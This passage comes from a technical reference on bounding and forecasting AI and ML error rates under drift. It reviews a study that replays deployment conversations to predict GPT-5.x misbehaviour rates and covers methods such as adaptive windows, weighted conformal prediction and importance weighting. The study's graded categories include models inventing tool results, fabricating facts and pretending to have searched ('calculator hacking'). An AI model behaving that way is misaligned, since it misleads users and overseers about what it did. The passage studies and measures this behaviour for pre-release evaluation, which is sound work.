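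Williams and colleagues sampled about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking. Another language model graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result.

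The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How well the old rates predicted the new ones

The study compared replay with a much simpler forecast, in which every category keeps the rate it had under the previous model. This previous-rate baseline applies the stationarity assumption across a change of model. The actual rates for some categories of disallowed content, given per 100,000 replies, suggest how risky that is.

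| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Across nine categories of disallowed content and three changes of model, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 comparisons. The rate for hate more than tripled, then halved, then doubled, while the rate for self-harm hardly changed through two releases.

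We can use the published figures for a rough backtest of the bounds in this reference. Assuming that each of the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations supplies one independent reply, we can compute a 95% upper bound on each category's count in 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. The actual count should exceed a valid bound in about one of the 20 categories, but it does so in eight, including hate, sexual content and lying about tools. In seven others, the bound holds only because the rate fell. The sampling margin is small with samples this large, so almost any real increase exceeds it.

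Replay did not clearly outperform the previous-rate baseline either. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but the registered test used an average score over all of them. With $p$ for the forecast rate and $\hat\theta$ for the observed one, the score for a category is

$$-\left[\hat\theta \ln p + (1-\hat\theta)\ln(1-p)\right],$$

and lower is better. Replay's average was slightly worse than the baseline's, with a p-value of 0.66. In other words, if chance alone had decided which forecast won each category, replay would have done at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

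The score weights each kind of misbehaviour by its observed rate, so common kinds dominate it. The two most influential categories almost cancel out. Williams and colleagues report that lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and replay had forecast 198, closer than the baseline's forecast. But fabricated facts rose from 268 to 322, when replay had forecast a fall to 127. Much of the remaining difference comes from one badly underestimated category, which the next part describes.

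A typing error also affected the result. The registered baseline listed the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse than it was. With the wrong number, the p-value was 0.20. Williams and colleagues found the mistake after seeing the outcomes and report the corrected analysis alongside the earlier ones. This is a good reason to check the inputs to a backtest before looking at its result.

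Replay did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine that changed less. However, nobody knows beforehand which rates will change a lot, and grouping categories by outcome biases the comparison. The baseline forecasts no change, so it is bound to do poorly in the first group and has an advantage in the second.

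Across 60 pairs of category and deployment, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast can score well on this measure just by ranking the categories correctly, because their rates range from a few cases per 100,000 to several hundred. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for using the previous rates as the forecast. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

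A fairer case for replay is that it predicted better than the tests developers ordinarily use. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluation consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For the 13 large changes in disallowed content, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times and Challenging Prompts seven times. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were predictions of no change, because no model had failed any of its extremism prompts. Replay's estimates of GPT-5.4's rates were also better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), although Williams and colleagues don't regard this as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

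### Where the replay went wrong

The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The rate under GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the previous-rate baseline was too low by a factor of about three, compared with about 21 for replay.

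Replay can fail because users of the new model write different messages, or because the artificial environment in which it generates replies differs from the real one. To separate these causes, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any difference between those replies and the real ones must come from the environment or from chance. If the results differ from those of replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, the difference must come from the users' messages and the earlier parts of the conversations.

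The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed.

Tools are a harder problem because their results depend on websites and files that change. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. The third model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the imitator had access to material such as the original session and the code as it stood at the time. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This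 is encouraging, but the experiment tested how realistic the simulations were and did not test the forecasts themselves.

The small effect of changed traffic is the more interesting finding for the stationarity question, because it suggests that users' requests stayed fairly stable over these releases while the model changed. But the GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January 2026 and the GPT-5.4 sample began on 12 March, so the finding covers a gap of only about six weeks. Williams and colleagues warn that new tools, world events and seasonal habits can all change what users ask, and that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do.

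The study's authors acknowledge other limits. The study omits business customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. It simulates one reply at a time, so it may miss how users and models adapt to each other. The grader relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of dishonesty, and future models' reasoning may reveal less. Because the conversations are private, outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

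OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its experiments could not assess misbehaviour rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages. The researchers also searched the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, found none, and concluded that no new kind occurs in more than about 0.003% of cases. This conclusion assumes that the search never overlooks a kind that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for the search's sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

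### Changes within one release

The rate of misbehaviour can change even if a team never updates its model. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly misbehaviour rates varied within each deployment with how much they changed between adjacent deployments. For the median category, the variation within a deployment was larger, though the largest changes came with new models.

The model was nominally the same throughout each deployment, but OpenAI also adjusted its standing instructions and other settings, so the comparison can't isolate changes in users' behaviour. Some of the weekly variation is probably sampling noise, too. If a week's sample contains 30,000 replies, a category with a rate of 5 per 100,000 will produce one or two cases, so one extra case can double the measured rate. The study doesn't show that time matters more than model updates, but it gives a team little reason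 to assume that a fixed version number means a fixed error rate.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations, since these should resemble future traffic more closely. They used a longer window themselves, which protects better against seasonal effects.

### Evidence over longer periods

The same researchers replayed much older traffic with the newer models. They used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

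That is a modest average loss for data two or three years old, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger errors in six categories linked to tools and multi-step tasks, which WildChat hardly contains. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll also report that 95% of the forecasts were within about 11-fold of the real rate, a range so wide that many individual forecasts are useless for planning. WildChat's volunteers may never have resembled ChatGPT's ordinary users, so the data's age is only one possible reason for the difference.

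*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* used 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018 to compare a model trained only on loans made before 2010 with one retrained every year on the previous three years. It measured the probability that each model gives a borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than one who repaid. Random guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over the years 2010 to 2018, the probability was 0.608 for the pre-2010 model and 0.661 for the retrained one. The pre-2010 model's performance declined gradually after 2012.

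The difference is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it, because the old model may also have had fewer loans to learn from. The experiment also lets the model learn from loans issued only a year earlier, which a lender could not have done at the time because a loan's outcome can take years to settle. The paper is a preprint with visible editing errors. It gives no error rates, so we can't tell from it how often a bound on them would have failed.

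The researchers also tested a simpler remedy. Each year, they adjusted the old model's predicted probabilities to match the outcomes of the previous year's loans. This reduced the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but a combined measure of the model's ranking and this gap varied about a third more from year to year. The paper suggests that the adjustment may have overreacted to short-term noise, a risk for any team that treats last year as a guide to the next. However, the study covered only nine yearly periods and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the increase could be due to chance.

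The paper also recommends a policy that retrained the model only once and still scored 0.641. However, the researchers chose the policy's settings by comparing many alternatives over the same nine years they then used to score it. This mistake, picking a forecasting rule after seeing the outcomes, makes the policy look better than it would have to a lender in 2010.

The first section's study of an ageing sepsis model compared only two periods, so we don't know whether the model worsened gradually or suddenly. A team would need to know this to decide how long to rely on a bound.

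### Turning past changes into an allowance

Instead of just counting misses, a team can record how much its error rate rose or fell from each period to the next. The largest rise so far is then a natural allowance for the coming period. If the changes are exchangeable, each one is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability that the next change exceeds all $n$ earlier ones is at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

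A team therefore needs 19 past changes for an allowance that holds 95% of the time. That takes 20 months of records for monthly forecasts and 20 years for yearly ones. OpenAI's study covers three changes of model, so even under this assumption, the next change has up to a 25% chance of bringing a larger rise in any given category than any of the previous three did. The study's 60 forecasts do not lower that 25%, because they all come from the same three releases.

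## Bounding risk when the error rate drifts slowly

An error rate can change a great deal over a year without changing much from one day to the next. If a team can defend a limit on the speed of change, the drift rate $\Delta$, it can still bound the current risk, and the future risk for a short time ahead. It then assumes only that

$$|R_{j+1} - R_j| \le \Delta.$$

### How much history to use

Suppose the team averages the losses from the latest $k$ periods. Drift can then pull the average away from the current risk by at most $(k-1)\Delta$, while sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. If $c$ is the sampling margin for a single period, the team has to add

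$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{k}} + (k-1)\Delta$$

to the observed error rate. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and, if we ignore a leftover $\Delta$, the margin it achieves:

$$k^* = \left(\frac{c}{2\Delta}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{margin} \approx 3\left(\frac{c}{2}\right)^{2/3}\Delta^{1/3}.$$

If the risk can drift eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the margin doubles. A team can't make its bound as tight as it likes by waiting for more data, as it could under stationarity, because data older than $k^*$ periods make the bound worse. It can tighten the bound only by getting more cases per period, and halving the margin takes eight times as many.

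These results come from research on training models. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) traces the assumption of a known limit on drift to a 1992 paper by Peter Bartlett. Later in the 1990s, Rakesh Barve and Philip Long showed that no method can improve on an error of order $\Delta^{1/3}$ under this assumption alone. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) measures drift by the discrepancy between two distributions, the largest difference in expected loss for any model under consideration. The task is easier for a team that has already chosen its model, because the discrepancy is then just the change in that model's risk.

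### A worked example

Suppose the example model now decides 1,000 cases a day, its risk is near 0.2%, and the team believes the risk moves by at most 0.001 percentage points a day. The sampling margin for one day, at 1.645 standard errors, is 0.23 points. The formula gives a best window of about 24 days.

| Window | Sampling margin (points) | Drift allowance (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
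| 1 day | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 7 days | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 24 days | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 90 days | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 365 days | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

A single day contains about two errors, which is too few to estimate the risk precisely. A year contains about 730, but the risk may have changed since most of them occurred. A window half or twice as long as the best one adds only about 0.01 points to the margin, so the exact length matters little within that range.

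The sampling margins in the table use the standard-error shortcut, which makes them too small when errors are few. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, the total is 0.43 points for one day and 0.08 for 24 days. The drift allowance is larger than necessary because it assumes every case is as old as the oldest one, but the average case in a window of $k$ days is only $(k-1)/2$ days old. Halving the allowance makes the best window 38 days and the margin 0.056 points.

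All of these margins apply to the current risk. To bound the risk $h$ days from now, the team adds another $h\Delta$, since the risk can keep drifting after the log ends. For a forecast 30 days ahead this adds 0.03 points, so an observed rate of 0.2% gives an upper bound of about 0.30%. The allowance doesn't depend on the window, so the best window is the same for any horizon. At 70 days the allowance is as large as the margin on the current risk, and at one year it is 0.365 points, which raises the bound to about 0.64%, so the team has to recompute the bound regularly.

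### Choosing the window without knowing the drift rate

The team may have no good value for $\Delta$. Han and colleagues choose the window from the data instead. The procedure has four steps.

1. For each window length $k$, compute the average loss $\bar L_k$ and a noise allowance $m_k$. The allowance comes from an empirical Bernstein bound, so it is smaller when the losses vary less.
2. Compare each window with every shorter one. If the risk has been stable, their averages should differ only by noise.
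3. Subtract both noise allowances from each difference. If anything remains, treat it as drift, and record the largest remainder for each window:

$$\hat\phi_k = \max_{i \le k}\,\max\bigl(0,\; |\bar L_k - \bar L_i| - m_k - m_i\bigr).$$

4. Choose the window with the smallest $\hat\phi_k + m_k$ and report its average loss.

Suppose the risk was steady for months and then rose two months ago. The 90-day average will differ from the 30-day average by more than noise would cause, so the procedure penalizes the 90-day window. Without such a rise, the penalty is zero, and the procedure picks the longest window because it has the least noise.

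Han and colleagues prove that this works nearly as well as knowing the drift. With $\phi_k$ for the largest gap between the current risk and the risk in any period of the window, and $\psi_k$ for the true sampling error, the chosen window $\hat k$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\bar L_{\hat k} - R_t| \le C\,\min_k\,(\phi_k + \psi_k).$$

Here $C$ is a constant times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of periods. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality because it compares the method with an imaginary oracle who knows the true drift and picks the best window. If the drift is at most $\Delta$ per period, the error is of order $\Delta^{1/3}$ up to that logarithmic factor, even though the method never uses $\Delta$.

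The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. For a year of daily data and 95% confidence, the noise allowances in the running example are 0.25 points for a 24-day window and 0.04 points for the whole year, so the two averages must differ by 0.29 points before the method counts any of the difference as drift. A steady climb of 0.001 points a day would separate them by only 0.17 points, too little to count as drift. An intermediate step in the proof limits the error to three times the smallest available sum of drift and estimated noise. That limit is about 0.56 points here, compared with 0.07 for a team that knew $\Delta$.

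A more basic limitation is that the estimated drift $\hat\phi_k$ is at most twice the true drift but can be far too small. The team therefore can't use the observed rate plus $\hat\phi_k + m_k$ as an upper confidence bound. The method estimates the current risk well, but to bound that risk or forecast future risk, the team still needs to get a limit on drift from elsewhere.

### How adaptive windows performed

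Han and colleagues tested whether the method picks good models, which is related to estimating risk but not the same task. In each period, they compared several candidate models on validation data from either an adaptive window or a fixed one. In one experiment, the models estimated the share of machine-learning preprints about deep learning each week, using 118,883 preprints from 2020 to 2023. In the other, they predicted apartment prices each month, using 211,432 sales in Dubai over 16 years.

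| Validation window | Preprints: mean squared error × 1,000 | Apartments: mean squared error of log price |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

Long windows did best on the preprint data, where topics drifted slowly, and worst on the apartment data, where prices changed more abruptly. The adaptive window was never the best choice but avoided the worst results on both datasets, as expected from the theory. A fixed window of 16 periods had the same scores on both, but the adaptive method doesn't require choosing that length in advance. In a simulation with strong drift and little noise, the adaptive method beat every fixed window.

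Han and colleagues also departed from the theorem's settings. They set the assumed range of the losses to zero, which removes one of the two terms in the noise allowance, and used a larger failure probability for each window than the proof permits. With these settings, the example team's noise allowances for 24 days and a year would add up to 0.09 points, and the method would detect the steady climb. This is probably the sensible way to use the method, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

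Mazzetto and Upfal use a simpler search. They start with the latest observation and keep doubling the window as long as the latest $r$ observations and the latest $2r$ give similar results for every model under consideration. When the results differ by more than noise can explain, they stop and keep $r$. Their method needs only one observation per period and far fewer comparisons. But its noise allowance doesn't depend on the observed losses, so it can't benefit from the low variance of rare errors as Han and colleagues' method does. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes this limitation for estimating how common each category of case currently is, including when new categories appear over time.

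Mazzetto and Upfal consider it unrealistic to assume a known limit on drift, and they show that relying on one can waste data. If a team assumes a limit of 0.001 points a day and the risk is actually constant, it will keep using only 24 days of data, while an adaptive method will use the whole record. The same happens if the risk alternates daily between 0.200% and 0.201%, because it moves by the full $\Delta$ every day but no past day is more than 0.001 points from today. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method of learning a classifier can beat theirs by more than a constant factor.

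### Giving recent cases more weight

A window gives each case either full weight or none, but the weight can also decrease gradually with the case's age. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses such weights in conformal prediction and works out how much drift can reduce coverage.

Suppose a model predicts repair costs, and the team wants an interval around each prediction that contains the true cost 90% of the time. Standard conformal prediction measures how far past predictions were from the true costs and makes the interval wide enough to have covered slightly more than 90% of those costs. The weighted version gives the case $a$ places before the new one a weight of $\rho^a$, for some $\rho$ slightly below 1, and makes the interval wide enough to cover cases with 90% of the total weight. That total includes a weight of 1 for the new case,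 whose unknown error the method treats as infinitely large.

Write $Z$ for the sequence of past cases followed by the new one, and $Z^i$ for the same sequence with the new case and case $i$ swapped. Barber and colleagues prove that

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i),$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the nominal coverage, $\tilde w_i$ is the share of the total weight on case $i$, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases changes nothing and the sum is zero, so the weights cost no coverage. Otherwise, each old case reduces the guaranteed coverage in proportion to its weight and its difference from the new case.

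If the cases are independent and their distribution moves by at most $\epsilon$ per case, coverage falls by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\rho)$. For $\rho = 0.99$ this bound is $200\epsilon$, and the weighted data are about as informative as 199 equally weighted cases. If the distribution instead changed abruptly $k$ cases ago, coverage falls by at most $\rho^k$, which shrinks as new cases arrive. For $\rho = 0.99$ this bound is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300.

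The experiments used the same $\rho$ and a target coverage of 90%. In a simulation with gradual drift, coverage was 83.8% for the standard method and 88.8% for the weighted one. On 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, the standard method covered 85.2% and the weighted one 89.0%. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the electricity records, both methods covered about 90%, which confirms that change over time caused the shortfall. On the original records, weighting recent data more heavily when fitting the model as well gave 89.3% coverage, with intervals 7% narrower than the standard method's.

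A team needs only a rough idea of how the data change to choose the weights, such as that older cases are less similar to new ones, but it must choose them without looking at the data. To know how much coverage it might lose, the team needs the actual distances, and Barber and colleagues leave open whether it could learn from the data that its coverage is in danger. The result describes average coverage over many possible logs, which is a weaker kind of guarantee than a bound that holds with 95% confidence for the log at hand.

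### The same idea for risk

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from coverage to any bounded loss that can only fall as a threshold becomes more cautious. With $N$ for the sum of the weights and $\hat R$ for the weighted average loss, the team picks the least cautious threshold at which

$$\frac{N\hat R + 1}{N+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 is the largest possible loss on the new case. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss on that case is at most $\alpha$ plus the same weighted sum of distances.

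In a simulation with a target miss rate of 20%, the standard method missed 24.6% of correct labels with sudden changes and 22.5% with gradual drift. The weighted method missed 19.6% and 18.2%. These are averages over the whole run. After each sudden change, the weighted method took time to return to the target, though less than the standard method.

The example team's target is far below 20%. Suppose the team wants errors on at most 0.1% of cases, not counting referrals to a person as errors. With $\rho = 0.99$, the weights add up to about 99 and the added 1 alone contributes 1%, ten times the target, so no threshold would pass even if the model never made an error. The team needs weights that decay much more slowly. With $\rho = 0.9999$, the added 1 contributes only 0.01%, and at 1,000 cases a day the weights halve about once a week.

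The drift term is then the difficulty. If the distribution of cases and answers moves by 0.001 percentage points a day, the expected loss can exceed the target by at most 0.02 points, which is tolerable. But suppose the risk rises by 0.001 points a day because the share of hard cases grows by 0.02 points a day. The distribution then moves twenty times as fast as the risk, and the bound on the excess rises to 0.4 points, four times the target itself. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that an additive increase in error can be large relative to a very low target. Their own bound has a sharper form that counts only changes in the sizes of the errors, so it ignores changes in the inputs that don't affect the model's accuracy.

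### Extrapolating a trend

Methods that use windows or fading weights estimate current risk from past risk and allow for drift in either direction. If the error rate has been rising steadily, a team might prefer to fit a line to it and extrapolate. Han and colleagues note that their method doesn't use regularities such as trends and seasonal patterns.

*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) extrapolates past performance to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that will do well in future episodes when the environment changes between episodes. The method estimates how well a candidate policy would have done in each past episode, fits a curve to those estimates by least squares, and projects the curve forward. It then adjusts the policy to improve the projected result.

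A fixed model's past results are already in the log, so we only need the curve. In the first section's example, the error probability rose steadily from 0.1% to 0.3% over a year of 10,000 decisions. A line fitted to the twelve monthly error rates gives, on average, the correct forecast of 0.4% for the following year, while the ordinary bound is only 0.29%. The line gives negative weight to the first five months. An extra error in the first month lowers the forecast by 0.05 percentage points because it makes the rise look less steep, while an extra error in the last month raises it by 0.07.

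Chandak and colleagues show that the unweighted version of their forecast remains correct on average if nothing is changing. However, it is much noisier than the plain average. With a constant risk of 0.2%, a year-ahead forecast from the line has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.045 for the plain average. The team would get about the same precision by averaging only one decision in thirteen.

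The forecasts did well in simulations of treating diabetes, recommending items and reaching a moving target. As the researchers made the environments change faster, two methods that only adapted to past data deteriorated quickly, while the extrapolating method held up better. But the researchers had programmed the changes, with patients' bodies oscillating between two states and users' interests following seasonal cycles. They also tried 2,000 combinations of settings for each method in each environment and reported the best, which a team with one real record cannot do.

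Other work puts uncertainty ranges around such forecasts. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) uses the wild bootstrap, which keeps the fitted curve and the order of the data but randomly changes the deviations from the curve, typically by flipping their signs, to create many similar records. The spread of the forecasts from these records indicates how uncertain the original forecast is. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) applies the technique to the whole distribution of outcomes and writes down the assumption it needs. In terms of risk, for a record of $n$ periods and a forecast $h$ periods ahead, it is

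$$R_i = \phi(i)^\top w \quad \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, n+h,$$

where $\phi(i)$ describes time through a few chosen functions, such as a constant and a straight line, and $w$ contains their coefficients. The important part is the range of $i$. One curve has to describe the future periods as well as the past ones, and the uncertainty range covers noise around the curve but not the possibility that the curve stops applying.

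Extrapolating a trend is dangerous at a turning point. Suppose the team now logs 100,000 decisions a year and the risk fell steadily from 0.3% to 0.1% over the last year, perhaps because staff learned to submit cleaner claims. A straight line predicts an average risk of zero for next year, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.08%. If the risk stays at 0.1% instead, it exceeds that limit. If the risk starts to rise as fast as it fell, the forecast error grows at twice the drift rate, because the line keeps falling while the risk climbs. In both cases, it would have been safer to assume no further change. When the trend is upwards, a turning point only makes the limit too high, so a cautious team could extrapolate increases and ignore decreases.

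Chandak and colleagues limit their method to changes that are smooth and that past actions did not cause. A fraud model will often violate the second condition, since fraudsters respond to its decisions.

### Where a drift rate could come from

The log offers some evidence about $\Delta$, but long drifts are easier to detect in it than short ones. At 1,000 cases a day, the difference between the error rates in two adjacent 24-day windows has a standard error of 0.04 points. A steady drift of 0.001 points a day would shift that difference by only 0.024 points, so the team couldn't distinguish it from noise. Between the first and last quarters of a year, the same drift adds up to 0.27 points and would be obvious. A year with no visible change therefore rules out a sustained drift at that rate, but not a few days of much faster drift.

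The limit $\Delta$ also has to hold in every period until the end of the forecast, so a value that only covers the largest past change may be too small. Suppose the team could measure 24 past monthly changes exactly and set $\Delta$ to the largest. If monthly changes are exchangeable, there is a one in three chance (12 in 36) that some change in the next 12 months will exceed $\Delta$.

The team can use knowledge of the process to choose a better $\Delta$. If the company signs up new customers slowly enough that hard cases' share of traffic rises by at most 0.02 percentage points a day, and the error rates within each group stay fixed, then the 5-point gap in error rate between hard and routine cases gives a $\Delta$ of 0.001 points. The team can then track the share of hard cases directly, and if it can recognise them when they arrive, it doesn't have to wait for labels.

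Setting $\Delta$ too low is worse than setting it too high. Suppose the team assumes the risk rises by 0.001 points a day, but it actually rises by 0.004 points a day. If the risk averages 0.2% during the 24-day window, it will be about 0.37% 30 days after the log ends, and the 95% bound will be at least that high only about 4% of the time. If the team had assumed 0.004, it would have used a window of nine or ten days, in which the risk averages about 0.23%. Its typical bound for the same day would then have been about 0.46%. That bound would hold, but it would be 0.16 points higher than the one based on the slower rate.

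No plausible limit on daily drift covers a sudden shift. If hard cases double overnight, the risk rises by 0.1 points, as much as the assumed drift rate allows in 100 days. To cover such a jump, the team needs a limit on the total size of the change instead of on its speed.

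## Bounding risk when the kind or size of the change is assumed

Even when a model's risk can rise suddenly, a team may know that only the mix of cases will change, or that the change can affect at most a certain share of traffic. In either case, the team can use last year's errors to bound next year's risk.

### Reweighting old errors

Let $p(x)$ be the share of past cases with input $x$, $q(x)$ the share next year, and $r(x)$ the model's expected loss on that input. Under covariate shift, $r(x)$ is the same in both years, so

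$$R_{\text{future}} = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{past}}\bigl[w(X)\,L\bigr], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The team can therefore estimate the future risk by multiplying each old loss by its weight $w$ and averaging, a method known as importance weighting:

$$\hat R_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,L_i.$$

Suppose hard cases will double from 2% to 4% of traffic. Each logged hard case gets a weight of 2, and each routine case gets a weight of 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. With ten errors in each group, the estimate is (10 × 2 + 10 × 0.98)/10,000, or about 0.30%. The weighted losses lie between 0 and 2, so the team can halve them, apply the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound and double the result. This gives a 95% upper bound of 0.51%. The earlier figure, with an allowance of 0.1 points, was lower at 0.39% because it took the two groups' error rates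 as known.

Unequal weights cost precision. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use a popular approximation for the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(X_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

At a 4% share of hard cases, the effective sample size is 9,800, or 98% of the log. At a 50% share, each hard case has a weight of 25 and each routine case about 0.5, which reduces the effective sample size to 784, or 8% of the log. The estimated risk is then 2.6%, with an upper bound of 5.0%.

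The approximation is too optimistic here because it ignores the losses. Half the example model's errors are on hard cases, which are also the cases with large weights. Calculated from the variance of the weighted losses, the log's effective sample size is about 6,000 cases at a 4% share and 400 at a 50% share.

The same method works for label shift if the weights depend on the correct answer instead of the input. In the earlier example, where the share of patients with flu rose from 10% to 30%, each past patient with flu gets a weight of 3 and each past patient without flu gets a weight of 0.78. The reweighted error rate is 13%, which is correct if the symptoms of flu haven't changed.

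### Where the weights come from

A team rarely knows $q(x)$ for every input. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, which requires no labels. If the classifier gives an input the probability $\hat p(x)$ of being new, its weight is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat p(x)}{1-\hat p(x)}.$$

The new inputs must come from the period the bound covers. For a forecast, the team has to assume that future inputs will resemble recent ones, or predict the future mix some other way.

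Estimating weights is much easier when the shift acts through one simple variable. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that wants predictions for its patients but won't share a sensitive attribute such as sex. If the other measurements have the same distribution within each sex at both hospitals, the first hospital only needs to send the overall proportion of each sex. The example team can do something similar if the cases within each group stay the same. From 1,000 unlabelled new cases, it can estimate a 4% share of hard cases with a standard error of 0.6 points. This adds an error of only 0.03 points to the estimated risk, less than half the sampling error from the old losses.

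The weights are hard to estimate when there are many inputs and no such simplification. Barber and colleagues point out that the coverage guarantee holds only if the ratio is known exactly or approximated well. Their own method uses fixed weights, which can compensate for an unknown change provided it is small.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani and colleagues apply these weights to conformal prediction. Their method gives past case $i$ the following share of the total weight when the new input is $x$:

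$$\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

The new case gets the remaining share, and the method computes the interval as it did with the age-based weights in the previous section. If covariate shift holds and the weights are correct, the interval contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, for any model and any distribution.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. In each of 5,000 random splits, they created a shift by resampling the test cases so that some inputs became more common. Ordinary intervals contained the true value in 82.2% of test cases instead of the intended 90%. Weighted intervals contained it in 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage varied more between splits than without a shift. With the true weights, the smaller effective sample size fully explained the extra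 variation.

This was a favourable test, because resampling the inputs guarantees covariate shift and one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the right form for the shift they created. The other, a random forest, sometimes produced much longer intervals. In about 2% of cases it assigned a probability of 1 to an input being new, which implies an infinite weight, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

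Moderate errors in the weights reduce coverage by a limited amount. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that many papers prove approximate coverage when the weights are roughly right. If the example team prepares for 4% hard cases and gets 6%, the two distributions differ by 2 points in total variation, so coverage falls by at most 2 points. This may be acceptable for a 90% prediction set. The same mistake matters more when the error rate is 0.3%, because it raises the rate to 0.4%.

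### New inputs with no counterpart in the log

The derivation divides by $p(x)$, so it fails for inputs that never occurred before. Suppose 1% of next year's claims come from a country absent from the log, and the rest are like last year's. Each old case gets a weight of 0.99, and the estimated risk falls from 0.2% to 0.198%. If the model gets every claim from the new country wrong, the true risk is about 1.2%.

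Weighted conformal prediction can reveal when the log contains too little relevant evidence. The new case's error counts as infinite, so the 90% interval becomes infinitely long when that case carries more than 10% of the total weight. But limiting the classifier's probabilities can hide this warning. If the old and new samples are equally large, a maximum probability of 0.99 caps an input's weight at 99. With 10,000 old cases, that is about 1% of the total weight, so the interval stays finite even when the log has too little relevant evidence.

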